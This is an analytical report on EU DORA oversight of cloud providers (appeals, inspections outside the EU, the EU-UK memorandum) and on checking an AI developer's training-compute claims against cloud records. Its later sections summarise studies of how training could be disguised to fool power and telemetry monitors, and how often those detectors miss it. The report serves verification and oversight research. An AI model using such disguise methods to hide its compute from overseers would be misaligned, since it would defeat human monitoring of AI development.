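This problem would be harder for an authority that wanted cloud records of AI training, because one large AI developer's business can be worth more to a cloud provider than the maximum penalty. But the authority would at least be demanding information rather than asking the provider to change how it works, and DORA backs demands for information with penalties.

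### Appeals

A provider that disputes an ESA's decision first appeals to a board shared by the three authorities. The board is independent of them, according to the EBA's *Joint Board of Appeal* page, although they supply its secretariat. A company can appeal against a decision addressed to it, or one addressed to someone else that affects it directly and individually. It has three months from notification to file a written appeal with reasons.

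The authorities take turns running the secretariat, and none may administer an appeal against its own acts. ESMA runs it in 2026, the EBA in 2027 and EIOPA in 2028. If the EBA leads the oversight of all 19 providers, as PwC Legal reported, EIOPA would have to administer any appeals in 2027 against the EBA's oversight decisions.

A provider can challenge the Board's decision in the General Court of the European Union. A further appeal to the Court of Justice is possible on points of law, but only if that court grants leave. In *DORA’s CTPP Oversight Regime*, Danis, Couneson and colleagues, lawyers at the international firm Linklaters, expect this sequence to make litigation slow.

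Filing an appeal does not automatically suspend a decision, but the Board can order a suspension. It ruled on such a request from Euroins Insurance Group in June 2023. Without a suspension, all six months of daily penalties could fall due before a court has decided whether the provider had to hand over the documents.

A provider's likely arguments depend on the measure it is challenging. Danis and colleagues expect providers challenging a request by decision to argue that the overseers did not explain its purpose properly or asked for too much. Halvard would have a fair case if the overseers demanded five years of logs from every server to check one monthly backup test, because Article 37 allows them to demand only what is necessary.

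Providers might challenge an inspection by arguing that the decision described its subject too vaguely or that the overseers had too little evidence to open it. The evidence argument looks weaker, because DORA lets the overseers inspect as part of an ordinary annual plan and nothing in Article 39 requires them to suspect wrongdoing first. In interviews, a provider might invoke the right against self-incrimination. EU competition law requires companies to answer factual questions but not to admit an infringement. By analogy, Halvard's head of operations would have to say when the last backup test took place, but could decline to say whether the company had broken the law.

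A provider facing a daily penalty could deny that it had failed to comply, claim that the overseers ignored mitigating circumstances, or dispute the calculation. The calculation is an obvious point to challenge because of the uncertainty over group turnover, which could make a difference of about $1 billion for Microsoft.

Recommendations are harder to challenge. Danis and colleagues suggest that a provider could argue that the overseers did not give it a proper hearing or that the recommendation is disproportionate. But under the EU treaties, the courts cannot directly review a recommendation unless it has binding effects despite its name. Halvard could argue that a recommendation is not voluntary in practice if it may lead to public naming and the loss of customers. The overseers could reply that the law expressly allows Halvard to refuse. Halvard may have a better chance of challenging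 the decision to name it publicly, since that decision causes identifiable harm and rests on a judgement that the company's explanation was insufficient.

An appeal against an order to suspend a service would follow a different process, because the order comes from the bank's supervisor. The bank could challenge it in a national court or, if the European Central Bank issued it, in the EU courts. The order would not be addressed to Halvard, so Halvard would first have to show that the order affected it closely enough for it to have a right to sue.

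### Challenges so far

A successful appeal against designation would free a provider from all these powers, so it is the most valuable case to win. Danis and colleagues wrote that some designated providers were understood to have already challenged their designation, or to be considering challenges to other measures. They did not name the providers, say how many or explain how they knew. As lawyers in this field, they are well placed to hear of such cases, but their account is second-hand.

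The ESAs published the first list of designated providers on 18 November 2025, so any appeals against those designations were due by about mid-February 2026. EIOPA's *Decisions of the Board of Appeal*, a list whose latest entry dates from 16 July 2026, contains no ruling in a case brought by a designated provider. Any such appeals could still be pending, or the providers may have withdrawn them. The Board may also have issued a ruling that is not yet public. Its decision of 3 December 2025 in a case between the insurer NOVIS and EIOPA appeared on the list only on 21 April 2026.

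Disputes over recommendations would come later. In *One year into DORA application*, IBM described supervisory actions starting in 2026 and expected them to produce individual recommendations. If an inspection ended on 30 June 2026, the recommendation could arrive as late as 30 September and the provider's reply as late as 29 November. The first refusals may therefore only now be reaching the overseers. On 3 December 2026, Business Quarter mentioned financial penalties among the framework's powers but reported no case of the overseers imposing one.

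## Inspecting providers and data centres outside the European Union

Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft belong to American groups. They have data centres in the EU, and a European bank can usually choose to keep its data there, but people and software outside the EU help run those data centres.

A fault abroad can affect banks in Europe. On 20 October 2025 an automation error at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia cut off a widely used database service. Websites and apps in many countries stopped working, and customers of Lloyds Bank in the UK had trouble using their accounts. Inspectors visiting Amazon's buildings in Frankfurt a week earlier might have found nothing wrong there.

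According to DORA's preamble, providers may serve European banks from anywhere in the world and need not store or process data in the EU. The overseers must start with a provider's EU companies and premises. If that is not enough, Article 36 lets them examine the places abroad from which the provider runs its services, but only if the provider agrees and the foreign authority does not object.

These rules do not affect Halvard Hosting, whose sites are all in the EU. Calder Cloud, another invented company, has its head office in Ohio, a subsidiary in Dublin, and data centres in Ireland and Germany that serve 600 European banks. A team in Ohio controls the software that backs up the banks' data.

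### The subsidiary in the EU

Under Article 31, financial entities may use a critical provider from outside the EU only if it has set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. That period has just ended for the first 19 providers. The requirement probably changed little for them, since technology companies of this size usually already have European subsidiaries.

This rule binds the provider's customers. If Calder had never opened its Dublin company, its 600 banks would have had to stop using it, but Calder would not have owed a penalty. The threat of making all those banks leave is as hard to believe as the threat of ordering them all to suspend a service.

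The legislators wanted an EU subsidiary mainly so that the overseers could collect penalties. An Irish court can enforce a penalty against a company with offices and bank accounts in Dublin. To collect it in Ohio, the overseers would need an American court, and American courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties. The legislators also thought a subsidiary would speed up the procedures through which a provider defends itself.

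DORA borrows its definition of a subsidiary from EU accounting law, which looks at who controls the company and not at what the company can do. A letterbox in Dublin with one director could meet that definition, although the preamble refers to "an adequate business presence". The European Supervisory Authorities filled this gap in an annex to their guide. Among other things, they expect the subsidiary to have:

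- the authority and technical means to obtain the 24 kinds of information that a critical provider may have to supply;
- access to the provider's relevant staff, so that they can answer the overseers' questions;
- managers senior enough to make commitments on the provider's behalf and to settle disputes that junior staff cannot;
- the accounts from which the ESAs calculate the oversight fee.

The ESAs will adjust these expectations to the size and complexity of the provider's business. The first expectation matters most for a company like Calder. Its Dublin office might employ 40 salespeople, none of whom can open the backup logs in Ohio. To meet it, the American parent would have to give someone in Dublin access to the logs or promise to send them on request. But the guide has no legal force, so the overseers could not penalise Calder just because its subsidiary fell short. They would have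 to wait until Calder failed to answer a formal demand.

### When the overseers may go abroad

Article 36 applies when the overseers cannot achieve their aims through the subsidiary or by visiting premises in the EU. It covers any site abroad that the provider owns or uses in any way to serve EU financial entities, including offices and rented space. A visit must meet four conditions:

- The Lead Overseer considers it necessary to perform its duties fully and effectively.
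- It relates directly to ICT services for financial entities in the EU.
- The provider consents.
- The Lead Overseer has officially notified the relevant foreign authority, and that authority has not objected.

The overseers could probably meet the first two conditions at Calder. The Dublin office can send logs showing that the backups ran, but the overseers may not be able to tell from them whether one engineer in Ohio could delete every copy of a bank's data. Calder might reply that a video call with the engineers would settle this. The Lead Overseer decides what is necessary, but its case would be stronger if it had tried the call first.

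Consent is a much bigger obstacle. Inside the EU, a provider must submit to an inspection ordered by the Lead Overseer. Article 36 gives the Lead Overseer the right to enter premises abroad but does not require the provider to submit. The legislators reasoned that an EU agency exercising its powers on foreign territory needs clear limits, "in particular the consent" of the provider. Calder can therefore refuse outright, and it can presumably also bargain, for instance by offering two days in the operations room but no access to the archive.

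Even with consent, the team has fewer powers outside the EU than inside it. It can demand information, examine records, take certified copies, enter the premises and interview people who agree to talk, but it cannot summon the provider's representatives for explanations, request records of telephone and data traffic, or seal rooms and files.

Losing the power to apply seals matters least, since a seal does little to protect digital records. Losing the power to summon people is more serious, because if the head of the backup team in Ohio declines an interview, the inspectors cannot insist on one there. They could summon representatives of the Dublin subsidiary instead, but those people may know the backup system only from what their colleagues in Ohio have told them. Inspectors abroad also need consent, so they cannot arrive unannounced and should rely even more on old records than they would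 after an announced visit in the EU.

### When the provider or the foreign authority refuses

If the overseers cannot carry out their work abroad, Article 36 requires them to use their powers based on "all facts and documents available" to them. They must also record what they could not check, explain the consequences, and take those consequences into account in their recommendations.

At Calder, the team could still learn a lot by testing a recovery in the German data centre and reading the incident reports that banks had filed. It would then know that the backups worked that day, but not whether the Ohio team could destroy them all by mistake. The overseers could address that uncertainty by recommending that Calder keep one copy in Europe that nobody in Ohio can delete. They would need to prove only that the banks would be badly exposed if the controls in Ohio were weak, not that the controls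 are weak.

It is less clear how far the overseers can hold a refusal against the provider. EU anti-dumping law also lets officials decide on the facts available, and it provides that the result may be less favourable to a company than if it had cooperated. DORA contains no such provision. Calder could therefore argue that the overseers may note what they do not know but may not assume the worst about it.

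A refusal probably does not lead to a daily penalty either. The penalty applies when a provider fails to comply with a mandatory measure, and a visit abroad depends on the provider's agreement. Calder would risk a penalty for keeping inspectors out of its Dublin office, but apparently not for keeping them out of its head office.

The provider would still have some reason to agree to a visit. The recommendation goes to the supervisors of all 600 banks, who must tell those banks about the risk it identifies. A provider with sound controls may prefer two days of questions to having its customers told about a risk. A provider with something to hide has more reason to refuse, so the overseers are most likely to be refused where a visit would be most useful.

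The same procedure applies if Calder agrees to the visit but the American authorities object, because the banks face the same unknown risk whoever blocks it. Calder might then receive a recommendation to keep an extra copy in Europe even though it had cooperated fully, which may seem unfair.

### The agreement with the UK authorities

Article 36 requires the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) to make cooperation arrangements with foreign authorities so that visits run smoothly. On 14 January 2026 they signed one with the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms and markets behave. Its terms are in the *Memorandum of Understanding on cooperation, exchange of information and coordination of oversight*.

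The ESAs must give the UK authorities at least three weeks' notice of an urgent inspection in the UK and at least six weeks' notice of any other. If the UK authorities do not respond within 15 business days, the ESAs may treat their silence as non-objection. Suppose Calder had a site in Manchester and had agreed to an urgent inspection. If the ESAs sent their notice on Monday 1 March 2027, they could begin the inspection on 22 March even if the UK authorities had not replied. A non-urgent inspection could begin on 12 April.

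This procedure applies only to providers that both the EU and the UK have designated. For any other provider, the UK authorities do not count as the relevant authority, so an inspection cannot go ahead on the basis that they have not objected. They will try to tell the ESAs which other British body to approach, or that none exists. The UK had not designated any providers when the two sides signed, so the procedure applied to no companies for the first six months.

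The authorities also agreed to warn each other about outages and to report trouble with providers they both oversee. The ESAs should promptly notify the UK authorities if they impose a daily penalty on Microsoft or if Microsoft declines to follow a recommendation. Each side will try to help the other deal with an uncooperative provider, but only if the provider has its headquarters in the EU or the UK. This seems to exclude the American groups, unless their Irish and Luxembourg companies count as having their own headquarters.

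The arrangement is not binding, and either side can decline to cooperate if a request would break its laws, impose an undue burden or harm the public interest. Its main value is probably that officials who already know whom to call can move faster during an outage.

The ESAs could sign the memorandum only after checking that the UK authorities would keep shared information secret. They compared UK law with EU requirements on what counts as confidential, who must keep it secret, how authorities may use it and when they may pass it on. EIOPA lists both the FCA and the PRA as "Equivalent". Under the memorandum, information also carries one of four colour labels that limit who may see it, and a recipient normally needs written consent before passing on the more sensitive kinds. Amazon had asked unsuccessfully for a similar system in DORA's own rules.

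### No sign of an agreement with the United States

The ESAs must complete a secrecy assessment before they sign a memorandum with any foreign authority. In September 2026, EIOPA's published list of these assessments had one entry, for the UK authorities. This is good evidence that the ESAs had no memorandum with an American authority then, although negotiations may have been under way.

An agreement with American regulators would be more complicated than the British one. At least three federal agencies supervise banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Each has its own rules on sharing what its examiners learn, so the ESAs might have to assess all three.

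The overseers might be able to visit Ohio without a cooperation agreement. Article 36 does not list one among its four conditions, so Calder's consent and a notice to the right agency might be enough. But the legislators wrote in the preamble that powers abroad "need to be fully anchored" in cooperation arrangements, and the ESAs' guide treats concluding one as a required step before acting in a foreign country. A cautious Lead Overseer would probably wait for an agreement. It would also have to work out which American agency to notify, and a wrong guess could give the provider or another agency grounds to complain.

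The overseers therefore have a way to inspect sites in Britain that has been tested on paper, but no comparable way to inspect sites in the United States, where the largest providers have their headquarters. An authority trying to inspect an AI training site in Texas under the same rules would face the same problem.

### British powers over the same companies

The UK has its own regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, generally on the regulators' recommendation, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. By law, it can designate a supplier only if, in its opinion, a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The test has no equivalent of DORA's 10% thresholds, so a supplier is less able to predict whether it will be designated or to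 avoid designation on a technicality.

The first four UK designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The UK has now designated nine providers, compared with 19 in the EU, and the government expects its number to stay small. At least four groups are on both lists: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Bloomberg. Bloomberg's European director, Constantin Cotzias, said that "a coherent global approach will be key".

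British regulators can require more of a provider than the ESAs can. Designated providers must regularly give assurance about their resilience, test it and report major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *UK and EU regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding to strengthen oversight* (2026). They must also follow six fundamental rules, which Out-Law News' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for UK financial firms. The regulators can appoint outside specialists to review a provider. If it breaks the rules, they can censure it publicly or take disciplinary measures, and they can make decisions that effectively suspend its services. Under DORA, by contrast, the overseers can only recommend a change, and an order to suspend a service goes to the banks.

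The UK rules apply only to specific systemic services, so a supplier's other business stays outside them, much as it does under DORA.

Lawyers at Pinsent Masons pointed out in Out-Law News' *DORA and UK inspection powers differ, EU-UK agreement highlights* that the memorandum makes ESA visits to Britain depend on the provider consenting and the UK not objecting, but states neither condition for British visits to the EU. The UK authorities need only report whether the provider has consented. This difference matters for Microsoft Ireland Operations, a Dublin-based provider that the Treasury designated in July.

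The difference may be smaller in practice. Officials normally need another state's permission to use their powers on its territory, and a non-binding memorandum cannot give British officials a right to enter a building in Dublin or Frankfurt. Florian Elsinghorst of Pinsent Masons expected the ESAs to act only as "conduits", leaving the UK authorities to deal with national regulators such as Germany's BaFin.

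### American examination of banks' suppliers

American bank examiners have been able to examine banks' suppliers for much longer. Under the Bank Service Company Act, which dates from 1962, the federal banking agencies can regulate and examine the services that another company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them on its own premises. The supplier does not need to be critical, and nobody has to designate it. The bank must notify its agency of the arrangement within 30 days.

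American examiners would therefore be in a much stronger position at Calder's head office than the ESAs' team. If Calder backs up data for an American bank, the examiners can inspect that work in Ohio without relying on Calder's goodwill. The American agencies can also give their examination reports to banks that use the supplier, whereas European banks learn only about the risks the overseers identify.

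The Act covers only services to banks, so it gives the agencies no power over what a cloud provider does for insurers or securities firms. Its wording dates from a time when banks outsourced cheque sorting and bookkeeping, and a provider could argue that it does not cover renting out servers. The Federal Reserve's visit to an Amazon site in 2019 suggests that the agencies do regard cloud services as covered.

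DORA's legislators justified the subsidiary rule partly by "the absence of comparable arrangements in other jurisdictions". That is hard to reconcile with an American law, already 60 years old at the time, that let examiners enter the buildings EU overseers would most want to see. The law was not designed to measure how much a whole financial sector depends on one supplier, which is DORA's main concern. Even so, an agreement to share the American examiners' findings might be more useful to the ESAs than permission to visit. The findings would only partly replace the ESAs' own inspections, since American examiners have little reason to check whether a German bank's data is safe.

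### Whether DORA reaches the parent company

Early in 2026, Clancy and Pielichata reported that risk managers were questioning how far the EU's list reached into the United States. One reason to question this is that the list names European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The European Supervisory Authorities had written in their guide that they would designate parent companies where applicable, which would let them oversee the subsidiaries. If the critical provider is Microsoft Ireland Operations, however, the designated company is itself a subsidiary of a parent in Redmond.

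The closest thing to an official reply is in the preamble to the UK memorandum, where the European Supervisory Authorities and UK Financial Authorities recorded that information requests to an EU subsidiary may cover any information about a non-EU provider's services to EU financial entities, wherever it is stored. On this reading, the overseers can demand Calder's backup logs from its Dublin subsidiary without going to Ohio, and can impose a daily penalty in Dublin if the logs do not arrive.

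The text of DORA supports this. Article 37 covers all information that the Lead Overseer needs for its duties and makes no exception for records abroad. But the memorandum is not binding, and its preamble refers to a "non-EU" provider. Microsoft could answer that the ESAs designated an Irish company, that this company has handed over everything it holds, and that the remaining records belong to a company they did not designate.

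That dispute could depend on the meaning of "undertaking", since DORA defines a provider as an undertaking that supplies ICT services. In EU competition law, an undertaking can be a whole corporate group that acts as a single business, which would include the parent company in Redmond. In EU accounting law, from which DORA takes its definition of a subsidiary, parent and subsidiary are separate undertakings. The overseers have a decent case for the wider meaning, since the ESAs assess whole groups when they designate critical providers. The meaning of the word might also settle whose turnover determines the size of a penalty.

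The criticism therefore looks stronger for inspecting buildings than for examining records. A team in Dublin could demand the logs and ask an engineer in Ohio to share a screen while searching the backup system, and it might learn most of what it would have learned there. But it could not check who could enter the operations room, or compare several engineers' unprepared answers.

A provider can also change what the overseers can inspect by moving its operations. If Calder moved an operations centre from Dublin to Ohio, perhaps just to save money, inspectors would no longer have the right to enter it without the company's consent. DORA does not require Calder to ask the overseers before moving.

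## Checking a training compute claim against a cloud provider's records

An authority checking an AI developer's claim about training compute would want to know from the cloud provider how many chips the developer had, how long it had them, and what it ran on them. DORA's overseers want different information from providers. A provider can usually determine the number of chips and the length of use from its billing records, but determining what the developer ran is much harder.

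### Twelve thousand chips for sixty days

The hardware method of estimating training compute multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends this method to regulators because it works for any training technique and reveals little about the model. The provider knows how many chips were used and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes their peak speed. The uncertain number is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the work achieves. Language model training typically reaches 20% to 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

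Suppose Larkfield, an invented AI developer, rents chips from the equally invented Calder Cloud. Larkfield reports that it used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its new model, which is below the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model needs closer scrutiny. Calder's records show that Larkfield rented 12,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so at full speed the chips could have done

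12,000 × 5,184,000 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Utilisation | Training compute if all the chips trained the model throughout |
|---|---|
| 13% | 8 × 10²⁴ (Larkfield's report) |
| 20% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 60% | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |

Larkfield's report is true only if utilisation was about 13%, or if many of the chips did other work. At 40% utilisation, the reported run would have needed about a third of the rented chip time, for example all 12,000 chips for 19 days or about 3,900 chips for all 60 days.

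Hardware failures would not explain such low utilisation. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Meta's Llama 3 lowered utilisation by only about 1%. Larkfield's report implies even lower utilisation, about 6%, if the 10¹⁵ figure is the 16-bit peak and Larkfield trained in 8-bit, because chips typically run 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit.

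Rounding is not enough to explain the discrepancy either. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allows any method of estimating training compute that the developer judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For Larkfield, the true value could therefore be up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which would still require utilisation of only 17%.

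A cross-check uses the model's size and the amount of training data. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), two to produce the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. If Larkfield's model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 13 trillion tokens of training data, and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 41 trillion. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, this rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within about 6% of a more detailed calculation.

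Erben and colleagues found that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, and suggested treating a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. Larkfield's gap is about threefold, which is larger than usual but far below their suggested limit. A tenfold limit would miss most developers with a reason to cheat, since a developer trying to stay under a threshold may only need to halve its figure. The cross-check also relies on parameter and token counts that Larkfield supplies itself, and a developer could falsify these carefully enough to make the two methods agree.

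### What each kind of record can settle

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues reviewed cloud providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers to find out which records they keep and how easily a customer could distort those records. The table builds on their classification and adds checkpoints, which are copies of a model that the developer saves during training.

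| Evidence | Who holds it | Does it expose customer content? | How someone could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and bills | Provider and developer | No, though prices and plans are sensitive | The two companies could agree on a false version, or the developer could rent through a shell company |
| Allocation and scheduler logs | Provider for machines, often the developer for individual jobs | Usually not, but job names can reveal projects | The provider could edit its logs; the developer could mislabel jobs |
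| Chip counters | Provider, if it collects them | No, but they reveal patterns of work | Whoever controls the software could replay old readings; a customer could disguise the work |
| Network traffic | Provider | Volumes and addresses do not; the transmitted data may | The developer could add dummy traffic or make the chips communicate less often |
| Power use | Provider, and the electricity company for the whole site | No | The operator could alter its own meter, or run work that uses unusually little energy |
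| Checkpoints | Developer, often in rented storage | Yes, they contain the model itself | The developer could withhold some or construct a false series |

**Bills** prove that Larkfield could not have used more than 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations at Calder in the stated format. It may have used fewer, because a customer can leave reserved chips idle. Heim and colleagues thought it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter the technical information behind its bills.

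**Allocation logs** are more precise because they record which machines Larkfield had at each moment. A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, would also record what each machine was working on. But large customers often run their own scheduler on rented machines. Calder would then know that Larkfield had machine 4,017 on 3 May, but not whether that machine was training the new model.

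**Chip counters** are easy to misread. The standard counter that Nvidia calls "GPU utilisation" measures how much of the time a chip was busy, not how close it came to its peak speed. A chip can show 100% on this counter while working at 13% of its peak. Finer counters of executed instructions get closer to the number an inspector needs, but they include operations that the Commission lets developers leave out, such as recalculating intermediate results that chips often discard to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Finding 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in Larkfield's counters would therefore not prove that its claim was false.

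Larkfield might say it used only 3,900 of the 12,000 chips for the run. Calder's network traffic records could test this explanation, because chips that train a model together exchange results constantly. If the explanation is true, the records should show a group of about 3,900 chips exchanging data heavily among themselves. Heavy traffic among all 12,000 for the full 60 days would be hard to reconcile with that explanation.

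**Power use** looks promising because every operation takes energy, but the amount varies a great deal. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write a chip's power as

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀,

where *F* is operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation and *P*₀ is the power the chip draws for everything else. A meter measures only *P*. On an Nvidia A100 chip, they found that *r* ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, mainly because of the number format. A dishonest operator can therefore do its declared work in an energy-saving way and spend the difference on hidden work.

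In the worst case, according to one calculation, a perfect meter could fail to exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could have done at full speed in the declared format. This assumes the verifier knows that the declared work really ran in that format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. Here the declared work takes 42% of the time, and the hidden work runs at double speed for the other 58%.

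That is a deliberately cautious upper bound, but they also constructed a schedule that would hide at least 0.41 of what the chips could have done. The disputed part of Larkfield's compute, 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, is 0.27 of what its chips could have done, so a meter alone might well miss it. If the verifier could also re-run the declared work and observe the chips' operating conditions, the bound would fall as low as 0.059, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations for Larkfield. These figures come from a few measurements on one type of chip, so they are a better guide to the size of the problem than to the exact limit for a modern data centre.

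**Checkpoints** are the closest thing to direct evidence of how the developer made the model, and are also the most sensitive. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that software built into AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it produced the snapshots, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could assemble an unmonitored cluster.

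An inspector with the training data, the code and two consecutive checkpoints could re-run the steps between the checkpoints to see whether the first leads to the second. Re-running 1% of Larkfield's reported training would take 1,000 similar chips a little over two days at 40% utilisation. Larkfield could still hand over genuine checkpoints from the first third of training and hide the rest, so the inspector should also compare the last checkpoint with the model that Larkfield sells. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that the technology for Shavit's full system did not yet exist.

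### Recognising training from the outside

If Larkfield says that most of its chips were answering customers' questions, an inspector needs to distinguish that work, known as inference, from training without reading the customers' data. Inference uses a finished model, but training also calculates and applies changes to the model, which leaves physical traces. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while power use from inference varies more randomly.

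By 2024, researchers had distinguished types of AI work with 95% accuracy on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues warned that year that this accuracy might not carry over to commercial clouds, and that even a 5% error rate could be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Studies published in 2026 tested the harder case, in which someone tries to hide the training.

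Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings every second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a program to recognise training. It was right 98.2% of the time. They then devised 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and tested the program on each family after training it on the others. Average accuracy fell to 92.2%, and the program caught the hardest disguise only 43% of the time.

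The program also wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. If Calder's customers ran 10,000 such jobs a month, it would wrongly flag around 300. A provider could remove most of these cases by looking only at customers with thousands of chips, but a flag would still be a reason to ask questions rather than proof of training.

Another weakness of built-in counters is that the operator's software reads them and could forge the readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The step in which training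 updates the model was especially easy to recognise.

They also tried four ways of disguising training. For each disguise, they tested a program trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the disguises. The fourth mixed inference with low-rank adaptation, which makes small updates to a few added parameters, and the program caught it between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The fourth is also poorly suited to training a large model from scratch, because it can change the model only in limited ways.

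An inspector can learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else, rather than learning what training looks like. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a single H200 running a small language model. The check, fitted only to data from inference and idle time, flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

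The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but the same rate on each of Larkfield's 12,000 chips would produce about 33,000 false alarms a day. The check also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the recording that set the alarm threshold, the check missed one of the disguised runs completely, with no sign of a problem.

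An inspector might prefer to use one power meter for the whole building, because attaching a probe to every chip would take a lot of work. When chips train a large model, they draw more power while calculating and less while exchanging results, in a cycle that repeats roughly once per second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that tracks this cycle even when it drifts. With two or more readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

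The strongest disguise varied the amount of work in each step. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of these runs over a day. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. However, all the power data was simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the detector.

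These results are encouraging for an authority looking for secret training, but Larkfield has never denied training a model on Calder's chips. The dispute is over how much of the work went into this model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer need not count exploratory research that contributes to the model only through what people learn from it. Larkfield could therefore say that two-thirds of its chip time went on experiments. Those experiments are training runs too, and data from power meters and chip counters doesn't show which model a run was for. Classification can therefore expose a false claim that the chips were serving customers, but is of little use for checking a claim that they were used for research.

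### Accounting for all the chip time

An inspector could ask Larkfield to account for everything the chips did, not only the training run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this compute accounting. If a data centre's verified uses add up to roughly all the computing it could have done, it had no capacity left for an undeclared run.

Larkfield rented 12,000 chips for 60 days, or 720,000 chip-days. Its account might look like this:

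| Declared use | Chip-days | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training the reported model, at 40% utilisation | 231,000 | Job logs, checkpoints, a partial re-run |
| Serving customers | 300,000 | Traffic to and from the internet, sales records |
| Research experiments | 150,000 | Job logs, research notes, interviews |
| Idle or under repair | 39,000 | Chip counters, power use, maintenance records |

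Suppose Calder's traffic records support only 120,000 chip-days of serving customers. That leaves 180,000 chip-days unexplained. At 40% utilisation, those chips could have done 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to bring the total to 1.4 × 10²⁵. The inspector would then know which records to request next, although the gap would not prove that Larkfield had lied.

Heim and colleagues had proposed a simpler version for cloud providers. A provider would identify the few customers with enough hardware to train an advanced model, verify who they were, ask what they planned to do and compare the answer with the technical records. It would investigate further if the classification was uncertain. They had in mind a US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, that required developers to report very large training runs.

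Erben and colleagues adapted the idea to the EU. They thought it technically feasible but legally difficult, partly because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggested considering a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud provider for records that support their report. Larkfield would benefit from this if its report were honest, since Calder's logs could show that two-thirds of the chips had been doing something else. But a dishonest developer would not ask for the records, so the voluntary version works only if an authority treats their absence as a reason to look more closely.

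Other proposals would reduce how much anyone has to reveal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that issue a receipt for each job. An inspector could add up the receipts and confirm that they account for the data centre's whole capacity, without seeing the models or the data. This would suit Larkfield, which does not want competitors to learn about its research, but it requires hardware that inspectors can trust.

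Baker and colleagues identified six possible sources of assurance:

- security features inside the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- physical sensors such as power meters;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

They thought each could eventually verify compliance largely on its own, but that people could still circumvent the first three until much more research and testing was done. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology. For now, an inspector at Calder would probably learn most by combining bills and logs with interviews of the engineers who ran the job. If five engineers separately describe the same three weeks of training, their agreement is evidence for the low figure that a power trace cannot provide.

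### Training split between clouds

Calder's records cover only the chips that Calder rents out. Suppose they show that Larkfield rented 4,000 chips for 60 days. At 40% utilisation, that is 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which almost exactly matches the report. But if Larkfield also trained the model on 8,000 chips at a second provider, the true total would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and neither provider's records alone would be enough to calculate it.

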